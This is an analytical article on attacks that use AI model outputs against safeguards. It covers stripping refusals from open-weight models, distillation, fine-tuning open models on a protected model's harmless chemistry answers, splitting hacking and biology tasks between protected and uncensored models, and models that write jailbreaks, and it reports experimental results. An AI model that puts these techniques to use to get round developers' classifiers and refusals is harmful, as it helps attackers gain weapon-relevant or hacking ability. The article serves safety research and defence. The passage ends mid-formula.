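# Using one AI model's outputs to attack another, and the rules that govern it

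## Outputs, safeguards and distillation: the background

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to the strongest models over the internet, while other developers publish models that anyone may download and run. A model's output is whatever it returns to the user, such as an essay, a piece of code or a visible account of the reasoning behind an answer. A person can feed outputs into another model as training material, as help with part of a task, or as an attack. In this way, the outputs of a model with safeguards can give a model without them abilities that the first model's developer meant to withhold. Whether any contract or law forbids this depends a good deal on who does it.

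### How a model comes to refuse

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine the strength of the connections in its neural network. Developers set the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages, of which pre-training is by far the most expensive. In this stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network and adjusts the weights as it goes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

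Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. The developer collects $N$ pairs of a request $x$ and a good answer $y$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The smaller $L$ becomes, the likelier the model is to answer as the examples do. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the weights towards the kind of answer they rate highly.

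Models learn to refuse in post-training, when the developer trains them to decline requests for harmful help. Developers also write jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get a forbidden answer, and train the model to resist them, though attackers keep finding new ones. This training mostly changes what the model will say and leaves in place what it learned in pre-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model that exists during training and has no safeguards.

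Since trained refusal is imperfect, developers add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A developer can therefore sell one set of weights with two levels of protection. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request in either field, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The classifiers also block some harmless requests. When it launched the first Fable model in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude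 Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, and said they fire in under 5% of sessions.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. A protected model is one that people can reach only through its developer's service, with the safeguards in place. Its customers send requests through a chat page or a programming interface and receive outputs, never weights. To open an account, they accept the terms of service, the contract that sets out what the service is for and what customers may not do with it. The developer keeps a good deal of power after the sale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether.

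### Why an open model's safeguards come off

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer loses all those powers over each downloaded copy. Any classifier the developer supplied is a separate program, which the user can choose not to run. Refusal takes slightly more work to remove because it is in the weights. The user can remove it by continuing the developer's training, using the same procedure, on examples that answer harmful requests instead of declining them.

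This takes little time or money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes. In one of the earlier experiments that Toh and Jain collect, a team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Many users do not need to do this themselves, because thousands of versions with the safeguards already removed are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. The original developer cannot recall a model. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the weights can keep them and pass them on.

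Some developers let customers fine-tune protected models through their own services, and researchers have used this to break safeguards, including those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting the release of weights does not fix the more basic vulnerability. That seems too strong. As Toh and Jain point out, a provider can detect such an attack on its own service and cut the customer off, but no one can do this for a copy on a private machine.

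However, removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, but those months may matter in a dangerous field. The largest open models also require substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the danger at the frontier.

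Developers of open models have accordingly begun to limit what a model can do as well as what it will do. Moonshot, a Beijing company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, modestly below the 90.5% of a similar version without the measure, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Still, filtering has an advantage over refusal, because a user cannot restore missing knowledge just by training the model to stop declining. The user has to find the knowledge elsewhere, such as in a stronger model, and train it in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that methods for making a finished model resist such retraining have so far held out for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

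### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone sends the teacher many requests, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student on the request-answer pairs, using the teacher's answers as $y$ in the formula above. The student gains part of the teacher's skill without anyone repeating the teacher's training.

Leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. Developers also use outputs from other models to train their largest systems. Anthropic, for example, lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training materials for Mythos 5.1. Distillation can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few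 as 1,000 examples taken from the best systems of the day. According to the report, distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret.

The formula has no term for where the answers came from, so a company shrinking its own model and a competitor copying that model run the same computation. Distillation is adversarial when the teacher's developer does not consent to it. The people doing it usually also evade the developer's access rules, as Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing in February 2026. Anthropic also argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in this claim, but it must be right at least about classifiers, because they are not part of the answers and remain on the developer's servers.

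### Three ways outputs work against safeguards

Training a model on another model's outputs is the route with the most lasting effect. An open model with its refusal removed will answer a harmful request, but badly, while a protected model could answer it well but blocks it unless the attacker finds a jailbreak. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested a way round this, which they call an elicitation attack. They asked a protected model only harmless questions from a field close to the harmful task, fine-tuned an open model on the answers, and found that the open model became better at the harmful task itself. In the table they use to present the threat, only the fine-tuned open model has both high willingness and strong capability.

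Refusal and the classifier both work as intended in such an attack. They check each request or answer for harm and correctly detect none. The harm arises later, when the attacker trains a different model on the answers, on a machine the developer cannot see. Both safeguards are weak because they rely on the assumption that harmless answers stay harmless in bulk.

The same is true of large-scale distillation by a competitor, where the requests may only ask for good data analysis. Anthropic describes requests that look benign individually and can be recognized as distillation only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some services now screen for this too. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests related to distillation as well as those on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But a detection method that relies on volume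 will probably work much less well against one person who needs a thousand answers and collects them over several weeks.

A weaker model can also get help from a stronger one during the task. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts, sends the harmless-looking ones to a protected model, and gives the rest to an open model that does not refuse. Kaunismaa and colleagues credit Jones and colleagues (2025) with showing that a pair of models can complete malicious tasks that neither can complete alone. Here too, the protected model's refusals and classifiers can act only on harmless-looking questions, because the harmful part of the task is never sent to it. The International AI Safety Report describes a simpler version with a single model, in which the user asks for the pieces in separate conversations and combines them by hand.

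For the developer, these two attacks differ in how long the attacker needs the protected model. An attacker who consults the model needs it again for the next task, so closing the account does some good, but one who has finished fine-tuning no longer needs it.

The remaining route is for one model to write the attack on another. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey later updated with work from 2026, reports an experiment in which reasoning models held conversations with other models and jailbroke them with an overall success rate of 97.14%. In this case the target's trained refusal fails and it returns an answer that is harmful in itself, so a classifier on the answers has something to detect, unlike in the other two attacks. The attacking model's own safeguards may have failed as well, if its developer meant it to decline to write jailbreaks.

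Developers use this technique for defence. Anthropic trained the classifiers on its first Fable model partly on attacks that its own automated testers generated, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*. An attacker can also combine the technique with distillation. In older research that Kaunismaa and colleagues review, people fine-tuned a model to imitate a closed system, developed attacks on the imitation, and then used them against the original.

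### Four cases

Refusals and classifiers depend on what a user asks and what the model answers. Legal rules usually depend on other facts, such as who asked, what that person had agreed to, and what was done with the answers. Four hypothetical cases specify those facts so that readers can apply any contract, statute or bill to each case.

A rival developer buys access to a protected model and accepts its terms of service. It then collects answers in bulk and uses them to train a model that it will sell in competition with the original. The answers are harmless and the new model need not be dangerous, so the first harm is commercial. The case resembles the campaigns Anthropic described, except that Anthropic says those used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Under some rules, the outcome will depend on whether the rival bought its access openly or lied to get it.

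Someone who intends serious harm takes out an ordinary paid account and accepts the same terms. They ask harmless questions, use the answers to fine-tune an open model at home, and show the result to nobody. To the developer, the account looks like a keen student's, and the developer may see nothing suspicious until the harm happens.

Someone downloads a dataset of AI outputs that a stranger collected and posted on a public website, and trains a model on it. The downloader has never opened an account with the developer of the model that produced the outputs or accepted its terms. The downloader may well not know which model that was, or whether the collector broke a promise by gathering or posting the outputs.

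A safety researcher at a university reproduces the elicitation attack to publish how well it works. The researcher has accepted the terms like any other customer and, during the experiment, holds a model about as dangerous as the malicious individual's. Several of the original experimenters worked at Anthropic and used its model as the teacher, but the university researcher has no connection to the company and no permission from it. The researcher plans to publish the measurements and an outline of the method, and withhold the dataset and the trained weights.

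## Training an open model on a protected model's harmless answers

The malicious individual and the university researcher in these cases would both use the elicitation attack. Almost all the direct evidence on how well it works comes from one paper by Kaunismaa and colleagues, released in January 2026 and accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### How harmless answers carry over

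The attacker chooses harmless questions from a neighbouring subject, collects a protected model's answers, and uses them to fine-tune an open model that no longer refuses anything. The safeguards let the answers through because each question has an obvious lawful use, and blocking an answer would be a mistake by the developer's own standard.

The training helps because harmful and harmless work share many techniques. Someone making a dangerous substance has to purify a product, check its purity and put the steps in a workable order, as any chemist does. The overlap can also extend beyond chemistry. One task that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested was mostly about laboratory safety, and training on almost any scientific subject improved the model's answer to it.

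### Measuring the gain

To say how much a model has gained, one needs a scale. Kaunismaa and colleagues use the distance between two models on the same task: the open model before the attack (the weak model, $W$) and a strong model that answers without safeguards ($S$). If $F$ is the open model after fine-tuning and $m$ is whatever score the graders use, then

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

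In a made-up example, the open model scores 2.0 out of 8 before fine-tuning and 2.8 after, while the strong model scores 4.0. Fine-tuning recovered 0.8 of the 2.0-point gap, or 40%. A result of 0% means that fine-tuning did not change the open model's score, and 100% means that the open model matched the strong one. The result is negative if fine-tuning lowered the score and above 100% if the open model overtook the strong one.

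The percentage depends heavily on which strong model is used for comparison. If a newer model scored 6.0 on the same invented task, the gap would be 4.0 points, and the same fine-tuned model would have recovered only 20% of it.

The headline figures average this percentage over the tasks, giving each task equal weight. The team first dropped any task on which the strong model did not beat the weak one by at least four times the statistical uncertainty in the difference. Because the percentage is divided by the gap between the two models, noise could produce a very large value when that gap is tiny.

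### The experiment

The eight tasks cover several stages of producing and handling chemical weapons, and they came from an earlier study in which Anthropic researchers tested the company's classifiers. The weak models were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba and Gemma 2 27B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The team started from a copy of each model that other people had already modified to stop refusing requests and posted on Hugging Face. The teacher in most experiments was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and the strong score came from a jailbroken copy of the same model.

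For most runs the team collected about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. So that the gain could not come from harmful material that had slipped through, it removed questions involving substances with a plausible use in weapons, a step a real attacker would skip.

The earlier study graded answers by counting how many expected technical keywords they contained, which Kaunismaa and colleagues found unreliable. An answer can contain every keyword and still put the steps in an impossible order. On harmless tasks, expert-written procedures from a chemistry journal contained about 40% of the keywords, no more than Llama's answers did, while Claude's answers contained 82%.

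They therefore built what they call an anchored comparison. For each task, a language model identifies three or four subgoals that a good answer must meet. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares the answer under test with several reference answers on each subgoal, looking at accuracy, detail and coherence. Scores run from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is about as good as the references. On the journal tasks, the expert procedures scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8.

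The team also paid chemical weapons experts to check the grader. The experts read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and judged which answer in each pair would be more useful to a novice. The comparison grader matched the experts' choice 88% of the time. The keyword count matched it 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 72% that would have come from always picking the longer answer.

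Two baselines tested whether the protected model's answers made a difference. In one, the open model trained on questions and answers it had written itself, to test whether the training procedure alone was enough. In the other, it trained on open-access chemistry textbooks, from high-school to undergraduate level, which represented publicly available information.

### What the team found

Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 38.8% of the gap, as measured by the comparison grader. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, gained least, at 24.7%. The keyword count gave a higher figure for the 70B model, 61.5%, but its performance against the experts gives little reason to prefer it. Both baselines produced small or negative changes.

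The table below gives the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. All of them use the comparison grader and measure the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training material | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook passages | −4.6% |
| Textbook passages recast as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Harmless answers, matched to the harmful set below | 33.7% |
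| Harmful answers | 50.9% |

Changing the teacher to Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, raised the result from 38.8% to 71.1%. Successive Anthropic and OpenAI models were tested as teachers, and within each family every newer release produced a better student. On one task, the student trained on Claude 4 Opus's answers recovered about 180% of the gap, so it comfortably beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

More training data also helped, though some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples while others were still improving at 10,000. Placing examples in the prompt without any training was much less effective, with a best result of 17.5% using 20 examples.

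The share of the gap recovered depended heavily on the subject of the questions. Answers from the branch of chemistry closest to the target recovered 33.7%, and answers from the same branch without its most relevant part recovered 28.6%. Biology answers recovered 16.9%, and answers from a different branch of chemistry recovered 11.2%. The biology figure is probably inflated, because one of the eight tasks was mainly about a biological agent. The lower figures for more distant subjects are the paper's best news for defenders, because they suggest that a developer would need to restrict only a fairly narrow part of science.

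Answers collected through a system guarded by classifiers produced about as large a gain as answers collected without the classifiers.

The last two rows of the table compare training on harmless and harmful material. The team generated both sets in the same way, but used a different method from the one behind the 38.8%, so the harmless figure is a little lower, at 33.7%. They interpret the difference between this and the 50.9% for harmful material as the protection that safeguards provide, a reduction of about a third. They add that a better teacher model more than offsets this protection, since training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus was more effective than training on harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

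This comparison probably understates how much the safeguards help. An attacker who could get harmful answers freely would not need to train a student, because they could give the harmful task to the strong model directly and recover the whole gap. Measured this way, refusals and classifiers cut the share of the gap that an attacker could recover from Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 100% to between a third and two fifths. The harmful training set also excluded every substance in the test tasks, a restriction that a real attacker would not accept. Because the safeguards hold back most of the gap, they are worth having, even if they hold back less than their developers had hoped.

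### Doubts about the evidence

The result depends on a language model's judgement of text, which has known weaknesses. In one test, the team had another model plant errors in good answers. The grader lowered its score for 50.9% of the errors and for 72.6% of the most blatant ones. That is much better than the keyword count, which caught 10.5%, but the grader still missed about half the errors in a field where a single error can ruin a procedure. It was also less consistent when the two answers were close in quality. When the team repeated the grading of Llama's answers against Claude's, 76% of the grader's points showed some form of agreement between runs, compared with about 60% when both answers came from Claude. The grader is therefore least reliable when the student model's answers are close in quality to the teacher's.

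Missed errors matter mainly because they may favour the fine-tuned model. A model trained on thousands of detailed, confident answers will learn to write that way, and a grader that overlooks half the wrong details will tend to reward it. Kaunismaa and colleagues reply that training on answers in other subjects, with much the same length and format, helped far less, so imitating a style cannot explain the whole gain. I agree as far as general style goes, but their result does not rule out that the model learned to give specific but wrong details about the right subject.

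Longer answers tend to score higher. The team estimated that on the most sensitive task, doubling the length of Llama's answers from about 4,000 to 8,000 characters might have shown up as a 44% gain, which is larger than the main reported effect. They therefore held all models to answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded those that were too far from that length. Only the experiment on the amount of training data lacked this control, so its results deserve less weight.

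To test more directly what the student had learned, the team checked how often its answers to four of the tasks contained a correct overall route to the product, in 40 attempts each. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed on the other two. The tasks that involve making a substance also showed the smallest gains overall. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the model's general technique and how it sets out a procedure more than its factual knowledge, though the rise to 11% shows that harmless data can occasionally teach a harmful fact.

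The error margins also reflect only the variation between repeated answers to the same eight tasks. They indicate how far the average would move if the models answered those tasks again, but not how it would change with eight different tasks.

The 71.1% also depends on the choice of ceiling. It is a share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it does not mean that the student came within 30% of Claude 4 Opus, let alone of the models on sale in late 2026. On the harmless journal tasks, fine-tuning raised the score of Llama without refusals from 0.81 to 1.41, which closes about a third of the gap to Claude's 2.6 but only about a sixth of the gap to the experts' 4.6. Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that these tasks are probably harder for models than the weapons tasks, so the shares may not carry over.

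The open models are also out of date. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. An attacker has little to recover when the gap is that small. Where protected models have since pulled ahead, there may be more to recover than in 2024, so today's figure can't be inferred from the old one.

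The experts judged which of two texts would help a novice more, but no novice tried to use the texts, and no laboratory work was done. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly notes that higher accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". The model's developers also ran a trial of what people could do with it, which found no gain in biological misuse over a comparable open model, and they considered practical barriers outside the model. The elicitation experiment included no equivalent trial, which would be hard to run ethically for chemical weapons.

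Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that if a protected model someday goes far beyond a dangerous threshold, an open model trained on its answers could cross the same threshold while remaining less capable. They do not claim that their student model could help anyone build a weapon. Their argument holds if the transfer is real, even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not dangerous.

The textbook baseline is the weakest part of the design, because textbooks mostly explain principles, whereas the tasks call for detailed procedures. To address the objection that plain passages make poor training material for a model that answers questions, the team rewrote the textbook sections as questions and answers, in roughly the same quantity as Claude's, and still found no significant gain. But this shows only that one free source did not help, which is not enough to support the paper's claim that "publicly available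 data is not sufficient". The baseline in which the open model was trained on its own answers is more convincing, because it used the same procedure and the same kind of question and changed only which model answered.

The team also checked whether fine-tuning merely repaired damage caused by removing the model's refusals. It found that removing them had lowered performance on harmless chemistry tasks by 0.06 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.60.

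No outside replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. One would be especially valuable because several of the experimenters worked at the company that made the teacher model. The original paper withholds the exact tasks and keyword lists for safety reasons, so an outside team would have to write its own.

The closest independent work concerns ordinary chemistry. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) describes training small open models to predict reaction outcomes, using the reasoning of a stronger open model. A student that began with almost no accuracy became a capable predictor after distillation and further training on its own verified answers, and a stronger student overtook its teacher through distillation alone. This supports the idea that a model can pass on chemical skill through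 its outputs. It does not test whether training on a harmless subject improves ability in a harmful one, because the students were trained and tested on the same kind of problem. The small student also readily gave up correct answers when challenged, which is a reason to doubt that a good score always reflects sound understanding.

A stricter definition of uplift would help future experiments. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) counts a cybersecurity task only if the strong model can do it, its protected version refuses it, and the weak model fails it alone. A pass on such a task is easier to interpret than a rise of half a point on an 8-point scale.

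### Risk that arises across several models

Even with these doubts, the experiment exposes a problem with assessing each model's safety separately. One team might correctly find that the protected model reliably refuses harmful requests, while another correctly finds that the open model will attempt anything but lacks the skill to do much damage. An attacker with access to both could still use them to build a model that neither team examined.

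Kaunismaa and colleagues call this an ecosystem-level risk, meaning that it comes from the combination of models people can get. The idea predates their paper, which cites a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor arguing that safety is not a property of a model, and earlier work on attacks that split a task between models. The elicitation attack adds a version in which the models are combined once, during training.

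A company can make another company's model more dangerous by releasing a better model of its own. Llama 3.3 70B had the same published weights in every experiment, yet the gain nearly doubled when the teacher changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. Any assessment that Meta made before releasing Llama would have gone out of date when Anthropic released a better model. Each stronger open model also gives an attacker a better starting point for training on the same harmless answers.

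Kaunismaa and colleagues examined the frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. When the paper appeared, these frameworks dealt with attacks on a company's own service and theft of its models' weights, but none explicitly covered someone using ordinary access to gather harmless training data for an unprotected model.

### Possible remedies

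The paper suggests that companies selling protected models vet people before giving them access to advanced scientific help, or check customers' identities more generally. The sharp decline across subjects makes this more practical, because the restriction could be narrow. It would still affect many students and working chemists who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons. Several companies would also need to act together, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI worked as teachers, and an attacker turned away by one company could try the other.

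The paper recommends that developers of open models test before release how much a model gains from this kind of training, and allow for better teachers in the future. That allowance is hard to set because a developer can test with today's best protected model but has to guess how good next year's will be, and cannot withdraw the weights if the guess is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for developers to assess open models under malicious fine-tuning. An assessment that used only harmful training data could miss this attack, because harmless data from a good enough teacher did better than harmful data.

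Another approach is to make the open model harder to teach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a 2025 finding that removing text about biological hazards from a model's pre-training data made it over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning than adding safeguards afterwards did. It also says that researchers do not yet know which kinds of ability this works for. Chemistry may be a difficult case, because a useful chemistry model needs the skills that carried over in the elicitation experiment.

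In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues raise the possibility of making open models forget dangerous knowledge or planting false facts in them. They also ask whether the attack works in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology, a question that remains open. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes up the first idea and cites their paper as part of its motivation. The goal is to alter a model before release so that later training on clean data cannot give it a chosen ability, while keeping it useful for ordinary tasks. Most earlier defences tried to preserve a model's refusals, which would not help here because the attacker starts with a model that has none.

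## Combining two models during the attack

An attacker could use an open model in a decomposition attack even if nobody could retrain it, because the attack involves no training. The open model does the harmful parts of a task, and a protected model does the parts that look harmless. The attacker needs the protected model again for each new task. Training the protected model to refuse more reliably does little to prevent this because, unlike a jailbreak, the attack can succeed without any answer that the developer would call a mistake.

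### The first experiments

Later work builds on the experiments in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Glukhov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that no system of refusals can guarantee safety, because a user can assemble some harmful results from harmless answers. Jones and colleagues added a second model. They observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong protected model will do the difficult part, and a weak model that rarely refuses can do the easy one.

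In one formal description, the attacker has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and, on each turn, picks one and writes a request based on all the answers so far. The attacker wins by getting an output $o$ with $r(o) = 1$ within $N$ turns, where $r$ tests for the harmful result. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse, so comparing the attacker's success with one model and with two measures what the combination adds.

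In one experiment, models were asked to write programs that did a stated job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest protected model tested, never succeeded alone on the 300 tasks, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded 2.0% of the time in one step and 3.3% of the time when it did both the harmless and harmful parts of a split task. When Claude 3 Opus did the harmless part and Llama the harmful one, they succeeded 42.7% of the time. The 3.3% control shows that splitting the task was not enough without a stronger model. Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, went from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus's help.

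A human chose how to split those tasks. In another experiment, the weak model proposed harmless problems related to a hacking task, the protected model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. With Claude 3 Opus as the protected model, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5%.

The grading was fairly weak, since GPT-4 judged whether each program worked, on tasks that Claude 3 Opus had written. Jones and colleagues also did not exhaustively try to jailbreak the protected models, and they accept that better jailbreaks might have outperformed the combination on some tasks. They argue that decomposition would remain possible even if nobody could jailbreak a model, since it uses the protected model as its developer intended.

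### A stricter test of uplift

The attackers in those experiments followed a fixed plan. In September 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested an attacker that adapts. They put a fairly small open model, with its refusals removed, in charge of the whole task. When this orchestrating model gets stuck, it sends a question to a strong protected model, the consultant. Each question opens a new session, so the consultant sees only the current question.

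For cybersecurity tasks, the team compared four settings:

- the strong model attempts the whole task;
- the strong model receives the whole task with an added instruction to refuse offensive work;
- the orchestrating model works with a scaffold, meaning software that keeps its notes, runs its commands and recovers from errors, but has no consultant;
- the orchestrating model works with the same scaffold and can consult the strong model.

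A task counts towards uplift only if the strong model can solve it, since otherwise it would have no ability to pass on. The strong model must also refuse the task under the added instruction, or an attacker could hand over the whole task and would have no reason to split it. And the orchestrating model must fail with the scaffold alone, because otherwise its success might owe nothing to the consultant. Uplift is the share of the remaining tasks that consultation makes solvable:

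$$U = \frac{\text{qualifying tasks solved with consultation}}{\text{qualifying tasks}}$$

These conditions exclude most tasks. CyBench is a set of hacking-competition problems with automatically checked answers, and GPT-5.5 solved 32 of its 43 tasks. Gemma-4-31B, the best orchestrating model, failed only 14 of those 32 without help, so an open model could already solve more than half of them. BountyBench is harder. Each task requires a working attack on a known flaw in real software, and the attack must fail once the grader applies the official fix. The table shows how many qualifying tasks each orchestrating model solved with each consultant.

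| Orchestrating model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

The smaller Gemma model gained much less from the same consultants. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Muse-Glimmer-30B is almost as large as Gemma-4-31B and solved nothing on BountyBench. On one task both attempted, Gemma-4-31B read the relevant files itself and needed three consultations. Muse sent the consultant up to 27 questions in one attempt, many about files that only Muse could open. An attacker therefore needs an open model that can already plan a long task, keep track of it and check the advice it receives.

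The counts are small, so the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 45% to 94% for 7 of 9 and 33% to 79% for 8 of 14. Luck may also have helped, because the orchestrating model qualified for a task by failing it three times and then had three more attempts with the consultant. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, and then has about an even chance of passing in three more attempts with no useful help. The smaller Gemma's 2 of 21 suggests that luck alone does not produce many successes, but a stronger model probably has more near misses. A second unassisted run on the same tasks would show how much of the gain came from the consultant.

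A more basic doubt is that GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the tasks with its provider's ordinary safeguards in place, and refused them only after the researchers added their own instruction. The cybersecurity result therefore shows that a written policy can block a whole task but still allow its parts. An attacker using the real service in that test could have asked for the whole task. Russinovich and colleagues point out that the added instruction made the consultant stricter than the real service, and they repeated it after every question, so it should have made the attack harder.

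### How much consultation adds in biology

The biology test used GPT-5.5's real safeguards. Its classifier blocked direct requests for help, and those requests scored close to zero. The team couldn't measure what GPT-5.5 could do without safeguards, so it compared only versions of the orchestrating model, on eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. An expert wrote a 100-point rubric for each step, and a language model did the scoring.

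Gemma-4-31B scored 62.3 on average when it answered directly. With the scaffold alone it scored 75.3, and with the consultant 83.1. The total gain was 20.8 points, of which consultation explains

$$\frac{83.1 - 75.3}{83.1 - 62.3} = \frac{7.8}{20.8} \approx 37.5\%$$

The scaffold accounts for the other 13.0 points. According to the abstract, consultation raised the score from 62.3 to 83.1, but that gain is nearly three times what the consultant added. The scaffold's share also calls for some caution, because the scaffold included information from the scoring rubric, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

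The provider's classifier seems to have limited the gains from consultation. They were largest on steps that overlap with ordinary biology and smallest on those closest to use as a weapon, where the classifier tended to block more of the orchestrating model's questions. On one such step, consultation added nothing. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.3, which blocks fewer biological requests, gave the same average of 83.1, so looser blocking did not help the attacker much overall. These scores measure the quality of written answers, and nobody tested whether a person could carry them out.

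### Models that write jailbreaks

An attacker model writes jailbreaks against a target model, reads the target's reply, and writes a revised attempt. The person running the attack usually chooses an open model without refusals, so that it won't decline to write jailbreaks.

The 97.14% success rate quoted earlier comes from *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), in which four reasoning models held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings produced an answer with the highest harm score, which happened for 68 of the 70. For individual targets, the share was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The choice of attacker model mattered almost as much. Across all targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests and Qwen3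 235B on only 12.86%. The study is better evidence of how little effort the attack takes than of how often it succeeds, since the attacker models had only written instructions and no special training.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, looked for a pattern behind such differences in more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. For each target, they fitted

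$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\delta + b$$

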